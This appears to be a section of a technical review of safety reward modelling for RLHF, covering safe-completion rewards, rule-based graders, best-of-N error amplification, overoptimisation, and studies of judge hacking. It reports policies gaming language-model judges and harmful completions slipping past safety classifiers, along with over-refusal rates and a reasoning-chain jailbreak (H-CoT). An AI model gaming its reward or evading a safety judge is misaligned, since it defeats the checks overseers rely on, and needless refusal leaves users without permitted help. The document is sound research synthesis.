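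### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The example rules for hard refusals require a brief apology with nothing added. A completion that refuses to design a bomb, explains the danger and suggests a safe topic therefore ranks below "I can't help with that". OpenAI later reversed this choice.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training used for GPT-5. It begins with two prompts that ask for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material, one worded like an engineering problem and the other worded to sound slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. It had learned to judge the request, even though any harm would come from the answer.

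The new method scores the completion instead. One model gives it a safety score $s$ from 0 for a severe violation of the content rules to 1 for full compliance with them. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1, which is high if the completion does what the user asked or if it offers useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

With illustrative scores, the four kinds of answer come out as follows.

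| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance: a working bomb design | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal to design a bomb | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial help: declines, explains the danger, offers a safe topic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full help: a complete history of bombs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Safe partial help scores higher than the bare refusal. A bare refusal of the history question would also earn only 0.1, so the reward discourages over-refusal. If a developer added the safety and helpfulness scores, a large enough weight on helpfulness could give the bomb design the highest reward. Multiplying them prevents this, because a safety score of zero makes the reward zero however helpful the answer is.

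Multiplying the scores works less well for completions that break the rules only slightly. Such a completion might score 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.45. That is more than a bare refusal earns, and more than safe partial help would earn if its helpfulness score were only 0.4. The policy can therefore earn more by breaking the rules slightly to give a more useful answer. The bomb design also earns only 0.1 less than the bare refusal, so the reward steers the policy away from harm mainly by scoring safe partial help higher.

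OpenAI also revised its rules on wrongdoing. Under the old rules, the model was supposed to refuse any request that resembled one for advice or instructions. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable but a detailed procedure isn't.

### Gains over o3 by type of request

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sampling four answers to each. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers. GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the team also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training.

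| User's intent | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Higher | Similar | Slightly higher |
| Could be harmless or harmful | 9 points higher | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | 10 points higher | Similar | More than 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 |

The controlled pair is better evidence of what the new training did. In that pair, the safety gain was on requests with unclear intent, and answers to malicious requests about wrongdoing became slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that allows small violations. The 10-point gain on malicious requests may come more from GPT-5's other improvements.

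The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and safety advice a higher one, so a model trained to stop giving bare refusals was bound to score better on malicious requests. This explains much of the gain on those requests, though the gain still has some value because many users would rather have the advice.

These figures come from OpenAI's own graders. The company also recruited people to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them its content rules. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. For the controlled pair, the safety figures were 90% and 87%. The human ratings therefore support the direction of the graders' results, but with a smaller gap, and OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the study.

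The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### One reward for every prompt, or two

None of these experiments tests whether a general-purpose reward model could have done the same job. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* comes closest. It compares a general-purpose reward model used for every prompt with a moderation classifier used for the harmful ones, on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

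The classifier reads only the answer and gives it a harm score from 0 to 1 for each of several topics. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. A bomb design with a harm score of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.2, while a thoughtful refusal, an empty answer and a remark about the weather would all get 1.

When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, refusing was an easy way for the policy to earn this reward. The reward soon levelled off, the policy's reasoning got shorter, and it began refusing harmless requests too. The researchers fixed this by adding harmless prompts, including some worded to sound dangerous. They scored the answers to all these harmless prompts with GRM, a public general-purpose reward model. GRM gives a low score to a refusal to explain the history of bombs, which the moderation classifier would never do.

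The paper's detailed comparison supports a narrower claim than its recommendation of separate rewards for a better balance between safety and refusal. The researchers measured how often each policy resisted four kinds of jailbreak and how often it answered harmless requests. Policies trained with GRM on harmful prompts fell close to the same trade-off curve as those trained with separate rewards. Training with GRM on an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts gave a somewhat shifted curve that the paper calls equivalent.

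The advantage of the split was that it allowed a wider range of safety levels. Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the policy steadily safer, eventually safer than GRM alone made it, but also increased refusals. GRM evidently scored answers to harmful prompts well enough to train on. A developer might therefore not need a separate safety reward for a moderate balance, but probably does to go further towards safety. These results come from one small policy and one reward model, so they may not hold for others.

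### Using rules to train a better scorer

Checking many rules for every completion takes a lot of compute during reinforcement learning. Developers can instead use the rules once to label the training data for an ordinary reward model, which then scores completions without the rules.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Most of these rules are irrelevant to any given pair of answers. Suppose five rules about weapons each score a refusal 0.8 higher than a bomb design, while the other 95 each score the design 0.05 higher for irrelevant reasons. The weapons rules add up to 4.0 for the refusal and the rest to 4.75 for the design, so averaging all 100 would label the design as better.

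Their method therefore picks five rules for each pair. Write $\psi_i$ for the score that a language-model judge gives an answer under rule $u_i$. The method chooses the rules with the largest values of

$$\big|\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)\big| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i),$$

where the last term measures how closely the rule matches the subject of the prompt and $\gamma$ sets its importance. A small model learns to make this choice directly, so the judge has to score only five rules. Li and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the subject term, choosing the largest gaps gives labels that carry the most information about the true preference. That can be so only if a large gap is a sign of a reliable score. If the judge badly misreads an answer under one rule, the gap will be large and the method will select that rule.

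RAMO is a public Skywork reward model trained further on about 1,000 pairs with the five-rule labels. The table compares RAMO's accuracy on the safety part of the original RewardBench with that of versions trained on other labels.

| Labels for further training | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should respond | All safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the original Skywork model | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
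| Five random rules per pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4's direct preference | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Five chosen rules per pair, RAMO | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

Choosing the rules helped, and RAMO had the highest safety score on the public leaderboard in January 2025. But most of the gain came from Do Not Answer, a group of requests that call for refusal. RAMO ranked about 19 more of those pairs correctly than the original model did, and about 8 fewer of the pairs with harmless requests. The pool contains only safety rules, which offer few ways to give credit for answering. Li and colleagues also used their rules to relabel 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and the results showed the same pattern. The reward model trained on the new labels scored 93.7% overall, compared with 91.2% for one trained on the human labels, but on harmless requests it scored 89.6%, compared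 with 94.0%.

PPO with RAMO raised the average scores of two small Llama models on SafetyBench, a test covering seven areas of safety, from 54.2 to 56.8 and from 76.7 to 77.4. Li and colleagues didn't run PPO with the original Skywork model, so the rules may not be responsible for those gains.

*RM-OPD* (2026) uses written rules to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. It first trains separate specialist judges for safety, mathematics and code. A single student judge then writes its own critiques, and training moves it towards the words that the matching specialist would have been more likely to use. During this stage, the specialist's prompt includes written criteria, which for safety cover both harmful assistance and over-refusal. The student's prompt leaves them out, so the student has to learn them from the specialist's guidance and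 doesn't need them in its prompt when it is later used as a judge.

Compared with reinforcement learning on all three subjects mixed together, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 76.2% to 84.0% for a student built on Qwen2.5 and from 62.9% to 70.2% for one built on a DeepSeek model. The written criteria account for only part of this gain. In a separate test on the DeepSeek student, they added 1.7 points on average across 12 sets of safety, mathematics and code tests, with the largest gain in safety. They also lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, and during training a judge has to write a critique every time it compares two completions.

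The gains also depend on the test. On the safety pairs in RMB, the Qwen judge scored 73.9% after all this training, while the ordinary Qwen model it started from scored 78.4%. None of these results comes from a policy trained with such a judge.

### Errors in the grader, the rules and the prompt labels

The main practical advantage of written rules is that developers can change the grading standard quickly, since a changed rule applies to every completion the grader scores from then on. They still need to retest the grader's instructions and train the policy again. Written rules also let outsiders see and dispute choices by the developer that are hard to find in a set of comparisons, such as whether a refusal should offer alternatives.

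Written rules are a reliable reward only if the model grading against them applies them accurately. Mu and colleagues' largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, while the three smaller ones scored 74.8%, 68.0% and 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Even the largest grader was only 82.9% accurate at judging whether a completion fully answered the request, which is the kind of judgement needed to detect over-refusal. These accuracy figures may also be too high, because the team measured them on the same 518 completions it used to tune the grader's instructions.

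The largest grader was 96.9% accurate on disallowed content. If a policy complies with 1% of dangerous requests and the grader is equally accurate on harmful and safe completions, then among 10,000 completions the grader would catch about 97 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 310 safe ones. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because plain refusals are easier to recognise than most completions, but a policy late in training can still receive more penalties by mistake than for actual harm.

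Rules can also be incomplete. Someone had to notice the US hotline number in answers about self-harm before anyone could write a rule about it, and a grader that checks 21 propositions will miss any problem they don't cover. OpenAI acknowledges that moving safety feedback from people to models reduces human oversight and could amplify the grader's biases. Human rankers read the answers and might have noticed problems they hadn't been asked to look for.

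Most of these methods also require prompts to be labeled as harmful or harmless in advance. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses that label to choose the reward, and Rule-Based Rewards use it to choose the response type. When Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, people agreed with the automatic label for 85% of the prompts marked for an answer and 90% of those marked for a hard refusal. If a dangerous request is wrongly marked for an answer, the proposition about disallowed content still counts against a harmful completion. But if a harmless request is wrongly marked for refusal, the rules treat a full answer as unacceptable and reward the policy for refusing.

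Multiplying safety by helpfulness reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. A history of bombs gets a high reward for being safe and useful, regardless of how the request is judged. But the safety scorer still needs the prompt's subject to determine which rules apply. OpenAI's rules also still require refusal when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed, so a user who wants the information can leave the intention out.

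## What happens to the separation during training

A reward model that misjudges only one harmful completion in twenty may still be too inaccurate to use, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring completions, including harmful ones scored too high by mistake. A few errors at the top of the score range can therefore do more damage than many errors lower down, and a fixed test set may contain hardly any of these high-scoring errors.

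### How selection multiplies a small error

Suppose 10% of a policy's completions to dangerous prompts are harmful. The reward model scores 95% of these below every safe completion and the other 5% above every safe completion, so its pairwise accuracy is 95%. One completion in 200 is then both harmful and certain to beat any safe one. Best-of-N returns a harmful completion if the batch contains at least one of these, or if it contains no safe completion at all:

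$$P(\text{harm}) = 1 - 0.995^N + 0.095^N.$$

| Completions per prompt | Prompts with a harmful result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 256 | 72% |

Selection helps when there are few completions to choose from, because it discards the harmful ones that the reward model scores correctly. With more than 21 completions, it returns a harmful one more often than no selection would.

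The formula assumes that completions are independent and that every prompt has the same error rate. If all the top-scoring harmful completions came from a tenth of the prompts, best-of-64 would return a harmful completion on about 96% of those prompts but under 10% of prompts overall. The formula also assumes that these harmful completions outrank every safe one. If they outranked only mediocre safe completions, a larger batch would usually contain a safe completion that scored higher.

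Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, generalise this point for right and wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. Pairwise accuracy determines whether choosing between two answers beats taking one at random. With large batches, the result depends on which group has more extremely high scores. The same argument works for safe and harmful completions. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_h$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_h$, and the harmful scores have the lower mean but the wider spread, the best harmful score catches up with the best safe one at roughly

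$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_h)^2}{2(\sigma_h-\sigma_s)^2}\right).$$

Two reward models can both have 95% pairwise accuracy but very different values of $N^\star$. If a model's harmful scores are one and a half times as spread out as its safe ones, $N^\star$ is about 43 million, which no developer will reach. If they are three times as spread out, $N^\star$ is about 30. The formula is approximate and ignores how common harmful completions are, but it shows that pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to what happens in large batches.

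For a scorer that only accepts or rejects answers, by contrast, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that wrongly accepted answers put a permanent limit on best-of-N precision, while wrongly rejected ones only slow its improvement. If the reward model in the first example accepted its 5% of harmful completions and all the safe ones, and the system chose at random among those accepted, the share of harmful choices would level off at about 0.6%. This limit applies only while the policy stays fixed, because reinforcement learning can make the wrongly accepted completions more common.

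Many products combine a safety filter with a reward model that ranks the completions that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that ranking can greatly amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of the policy's completions are harmful, pass the filter and outrank every safe completion, the system returns one of them about 63% of the time when it samples 100 completions and 99% of the time when it samples 500. In their language-model experiments, harm rose with the number of completions sampled, mainly because the harmful completions that passed became more likely to outrank every safe one.

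Wachi and colleagues also show how to limit this amplification. Let $\kappa$ be the harmful share of completions that pass the filter, and let $C$ measure how strongly selection concentrates on particular completions, with $C=1$ meaning that it doesn't favour any. The chance of returning harm is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)},$$

whatever the batch size. With $\kappa$ at 1% and $C$ at 2, the limit is about 11%. Weaker selection can't remove the original 1%, which would require a better filter.

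### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training or selection that raises the reward model's score while true quality or safety falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so Gao and colleagues treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

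The gold score rose and then fell, although the proxy score continued to rise. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula using batches of up to 1,000 completions, and it then correctly predicted results for batches of up to 60,000.

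Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall in gold score. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. Random noise in the scores would waste some of the optimisation but, in their simple model of noise, wouldn't reverse the gains. Their explanation supports retraining the reward model between rounds, as Meta and the Safe RLHF team did. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score.

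Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure the effect of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

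$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. Moving the policy further than $\log M$ therefore risks overoptimisation without adding to the achievable gain. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data limit by only about 12%.

All these studies measure general quality, usually as judged by another model. Safety can fall while general quality rises, as it did in the Tulu 3 DPO models.

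### Training against a fixed judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics, with a language-model judge providing the whole reward. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used only to measure progress. The table covers the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
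|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were generally fooled less (rank correlation −0.69).

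However, errors in the reward don't always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code training with tests that passed some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive feedback went to errors. Even so, the paper detected no increase in the policy's use of these errors, most of which were about as common before training.

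In safety training, a policy could plausibly learn either to write harmful completions that its judge misses or to refuse. Refusing would remove the harm that the judge misses as well as the harm it catches.

### Share and amount of passed harm

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested this directly using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability $p$ that a completion is harmful. The main reward for completions to harmful prompts was $1-p$. They treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave at least 93% probability to either "harmful" or "harmless". In some other runs, they sent only the less certain cases to a second judge, so it never checked harmful completions that Jev had confidently rated harmless.

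Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 completions that people had labelled harmful (11.2%) and raised no confident false alarms. Two open guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had similar miss rates when allowed to set aside the same proportion of uncertain cases. Of the 30 completions Jev passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3 of them if its errors were independent of Jev's, so adding another judge gives less protection than its accuracy suggests.

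The study then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled completions for measurement but had no effect on the reward. Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities on harmful prompts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{harmful completions confidently passed}}{\text{all harmful completions}}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{harmful completions confidently passed}}{\text{all completions}}.$$

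In one Llama run, the share of harmful completions that Jev confidently passed rose during training, even though their number fell. Early in training, Qwen3Guard labeled 1,030 of every 10,000 completions harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 148 of those (14%). Later, Qwen3Guard labeled 300 of every 10,000 harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 54 (18%). The share rose because training removed the other harmful completions faster.

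Lee and colleagues call this concentration. If the amount rises significantly, they call it escape, meaning that the policy is producing more harm that the judge confidently misses. The table compares Qwen3Guard's results, in percentages, between the first 50 steps and steps 150–299 for all 11 runs that used Jev's probability.

| Policy and reward | All harmful completions | Amount passed | Share passed |
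|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 14.3 → 18.1 |
| Llama, probability | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 12.5 → 32.1 |
| Llama, weaker optimisation | 15.3 → 5.9 | 1.69 → 1.04 | 11.1 → 17.6 |
| Llama, weaker optimisation | 15.4 → 5.9 | 1.57 → 1.09 | 10.2 → 18.4 |
| Llama, stronger optimisation | 10.8 → 2.5 | 1.91 → 0.77 | 17.7 → 31.2 |
| Llama, with helpfulness term | 7.7 → 3.0 | 1.25 → 0.47 | 16.1 → 15.2 |
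| Llama, with helpfulness term | 13.2 → 1.7 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 10.9 → 27.8 |
| Qwen, probability | 13.6 → 4.5 | 1.62 → 1.19 | 11.9 → 26.4 |
| Qwen, probability | 13.0 → 3.7 | 1.14 → 0.45 | 8.7 → 12.2 |
| Qwen, with helpfulness term | 12.5 → 2.5 | 1.34 → 0.42 | 10.8 → 17.1 |
| Qwen, with helpfulness term | 14.1 → 1.3 | 1.02 → 0.03 | 7.2 → 2.5 |

The amount fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine, so a developer who tracked only the share would have concluded that most of the runs were going wrong. By gpt-oss's labels, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

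These results are good evidence that a judge with a known weakness can still give a useful reward. But they come from 300 training steps on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. A longer run might reverse the trend, as happened to the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Binary rewards and another judge

Lee and colleagues also replaced Jev's probability with a reward of 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In separate runs, they based the reward on WildGuard's probability instead. They ran both versions only on Llama.

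| Reward | Amount passed, Qwen3Guard | Amount passed, gpt-oss | Final HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, binary | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 16.3 |
| Jev, binary | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.7 |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 4.0 |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 | 6.3 |

With the binary reward, the amount of passed harm rose significantly in both runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, which meets the criterion for escape. This increase would not have shown up on HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with 300 harmful requests, because the policy's attack success rate (the share of requests it complied with) was 28.7% before training and fell in both runs.

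The binary reward gives GRPO much less to learn from, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose eight completions all get the same reward. With the binary reward, 92% of harmful-prompt groups were like this, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability. The remaining groups had much larger differences in reward. This may explain the increase, but the evidence is limited. In a later breakdown of the data, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and according to gpt-oss, the change on those prompts was not significant.

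In the WildGuard runs, the result depended on which model labelled the completions. Qwen3Guard's labels showed almost no change, while gpt-oss's showed a rise in both runs, which was significant in one. In that run, gpt-oss labelled as harmful 310 completions from late in training that WildGuard had confidently rated harmless. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of them unsafe. Nobody checked these completions by hand, so WildGuard may have missed harmful completions or gpt-oss may have been too strict.

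### What people found in the passed completions

In the human audit, two annotators labelled 200 completions from the last 50 steps of the two Llama runs with weaker optimisation. The sample included 60 completions that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial. Under the final human labels, only 13.3% of these 60 were harmful (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), as were 11.1% of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe. The amounts in the tables, which count only "unsafe" labels, are therefore probably much too high.

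People disagreed about many of these cases too. Of the 60 completions, 33.3% were called harmful by at least one annotator, but no confident miss was called harmful by both. Some of the apparent blind spot may come from disagreement about the content rules.

Across the whole sample, Jev confidently passed 10 completions that were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in the runs that referred uncertain cases, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten disputed cases are too few to establish a general miss rate, but they are a reason not to replace people with a stronger language model.

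The audit also can't confirm that undetected harm fell during training, because it includes no completions from the early steps. It covers only two of the four runs in which the fall wasn't significant, and it doesn't cover the binary or WildGuard runs.

### Safety gains and their cost

When Jev's probability was the only reward, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 0.287 to 0.040 in one run and 0.153 in the other. With a helpfulness term added for harmless and general prompts, it fell to 0.017 and 0.033. The often-quoted result of "at most 0.033" is for Llama trained with the combined reward, at the final checkpoint.

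The helpfulness term also helped preserve the quality of ordinary answers. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained on probability alone to the original Llama in only 23% and 34% of comparisons, but preferred the combined version in 59% and 53%. On Qwen, the judge preferred even the combined version to the original in only 44% and 47% of comparisons.

Over-refusal remained a problem. The original Qwen refused 17.9% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training with the combined reward raised this to 70.2% in one run and 26.6% in the other. Results also varied between checkpoints. One Llama run trained with only the probability reward had an attack success of 0.013 at step 200 and 0.153 at step 300, so a developer who tested only the final checkpoint would have missed a much safer one.

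### Equal accuracy, opposite results

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write an explanation before choosing between answers. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On pairs from RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 87.9% and 88.5%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

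Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations. The table shows how often a judge reached the correct verdict but gave reasons that missed the decisive difference.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In a safety comparison, a judge that misses the decisive difference may be relying on a surface cue, such as a refusal's polite tone.

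Across the judges tested, the trained policies' average results correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often the judge gave both the right verdict and the right reasons, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy alone. These correlations come from few judges, and the one that caused the collapse probably has a large effect on them. In one exception, training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts made its reasons worse on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

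Lai and colleagues' own method rewards the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons are right. It raised the policy's average from 53.9 before training to 61.7, but none of the eight policy tests measures safety. Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. A judge's explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict, so good reasons don't prove that a judge is safe to train on, though poor reasons are a useful warning.

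### Checks before and during training

Before training, a developer should look at the harmful completions with the highest scores, because these matter more than the average error. When people label the policy's own completions, the sample should include some that the judge passes with high confidence. If the judge gives explanations for its verdicts, the labelers should also check whether those explanations identify the actual harm. Perturbation tests can add cases that ordinary sampling would miss.

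No practical sample can rule out every rare error. If people label 600 independent completions and find no harmful one that outranks the safe ones, they can be 95% confident that such errors make up less than about 0.5% of completions. In the first example, that rate was enough for best-of-64 to return a harmful answer on 27% of prompts. Keeping the share of affected prompts below 1% would require an error rate below about 0.016%, and confirming that would take around 19,000 labeled completions with no such error. Developers therefore also need to limit the batch size or the length of training, and keep measuring as the policy changes.

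A rising reward during training isn't evidence of success, since it rose in both *R-Align* runs. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the share and the amount of passed harm with two models that play no part in the reward. Under their protocol, a run passes if the amount falls significantly by the main model's labels. If it rises significantly, the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. If the change is unclear, or the second model shows a significant rise, people should audit the completions. Lee and colleagues fixed only the confidence threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from this study, so the protocol still needs testing on other judges.

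An audit should sample both early and late completions, because a late sample alone can't show a trend. It should include completions that every model rates as safe, because the models miss some of the same harmful answers. Developers should also test several checkpoints for harmful compliance, over-refusal and general helpfulness, and keep the best one, which may not be the last.

A new version of the judge needs its own checks. When Jev was updated, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 completions for $0.14 and found that the two versions agreed on 98% to 99% of them. The new version still confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful completions. The protocol also requires new training runs after an update, because agreement on old completions can't show how a policy will respond to the new scores. Switching to a different judge means repeating every stage, including the human audit.

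## What the limits imply for RLHF as a safety technique

Even a developer who runs all of these checks has to decide how far to trust the training to have made the model safe. The argument against treating the training as proof of safety has four premises.

1. Training can favour safe answers only where the reward separates them from harmful ones.
2. The separation is incomplete for some answers that the policy can produce.
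3. Training changes which answers the policy produces.
4. Refitting the reward to the new answers is costly, and the refitted reward makes mistakes too.

If all four hold, reward-based training alone can't establish that a model is safe. A guarantee of safety would have to cover every answer the policy might give, including answers to requests that nobody has tried. RLHF may still reduce harm on average, and measurements support this, such as the fall in HarmBench attack success when Lee and colleagues trained Llama against Jev.

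*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured harm at successive stages of training in the openly released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. Unlike the Instruct version, the Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one answer to each harmful request in two test sets. The table gives the percentage of final answers it called unsafe.

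| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after demonstrations | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after demonstrations | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Training made both versions much safer, but most of the improvement came from demonstrations, written answers that the model learns to imitate. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning brought it back down on SORRY-Bench. These figures are therefore better evidence for safety training as a whole than for reinforcement learning. Some other OLMo checkpoints were trained with reinforcement learning without demonstrations first. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks,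 which is worse than the base model. The checkpoints differ in data as well as objective, but reinforcement learning doesn't reduce harm unless something in the training favours safety.

### When two answers get the same score

If the reward model gives a safe answer and a harmful one the same score, the exact solution to the RLHF objective leaves their relative odds unchanged. A policy that wrote the harmful answer once for every 99 times it wrote the safe one before training would still do so at the optimum.

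That solution treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Learning to refuse requests for bomb designs may also make the policy refuse requests for poison recipes, even if the reward model can't recognise the recipes as harmful. The Jev runs are good evidence that this happens. When Jev's probability was the reward, harmful completions that Jev confidently rated harmless became rarer, even though they earned almost the full reward.

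The premise is too strong, because training can favour safe answers even where the reward doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones. But the reward doesn't control this spillover, which can also favour harmful answers. When Lee and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no reward from the same judge, the same kind of completion became more common. Developers therefore have to measure whether the spillover occurred.

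### Mistakes that may never come up

A reward model can misjudge an answer without consequence if the policy never writes that answer. Some apparent mistakes are also disagreements about the content rules. In the audit of the Jev runs, people judged most of the suspicious completions harmless. On this view, a developer should care about how often users receive harmful answers, not whether the reward model ranks every possible answer correctly.

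This reply works better for ordinary users than for attackers, who look for the requests on which the policy does worst. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models with SARA, a method that rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. After training, about 95% of the models' answers to ordinary harmful requests were safe. Under H-CoT, an attack on the model's reasoning that the training hadn't included, only 52% of one model's answers and 56% of the other's were safe, up from 16% for both before training.

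These failures show that a low failure rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a low rate on another. They don't show that the reward model scored any answers wrongly, because it may never have scored answers to prompts like these. An error in the reward model that never appears in testing may matter once someone finds a prompt that triggers it.

### Whether a safe starting policy stays safe

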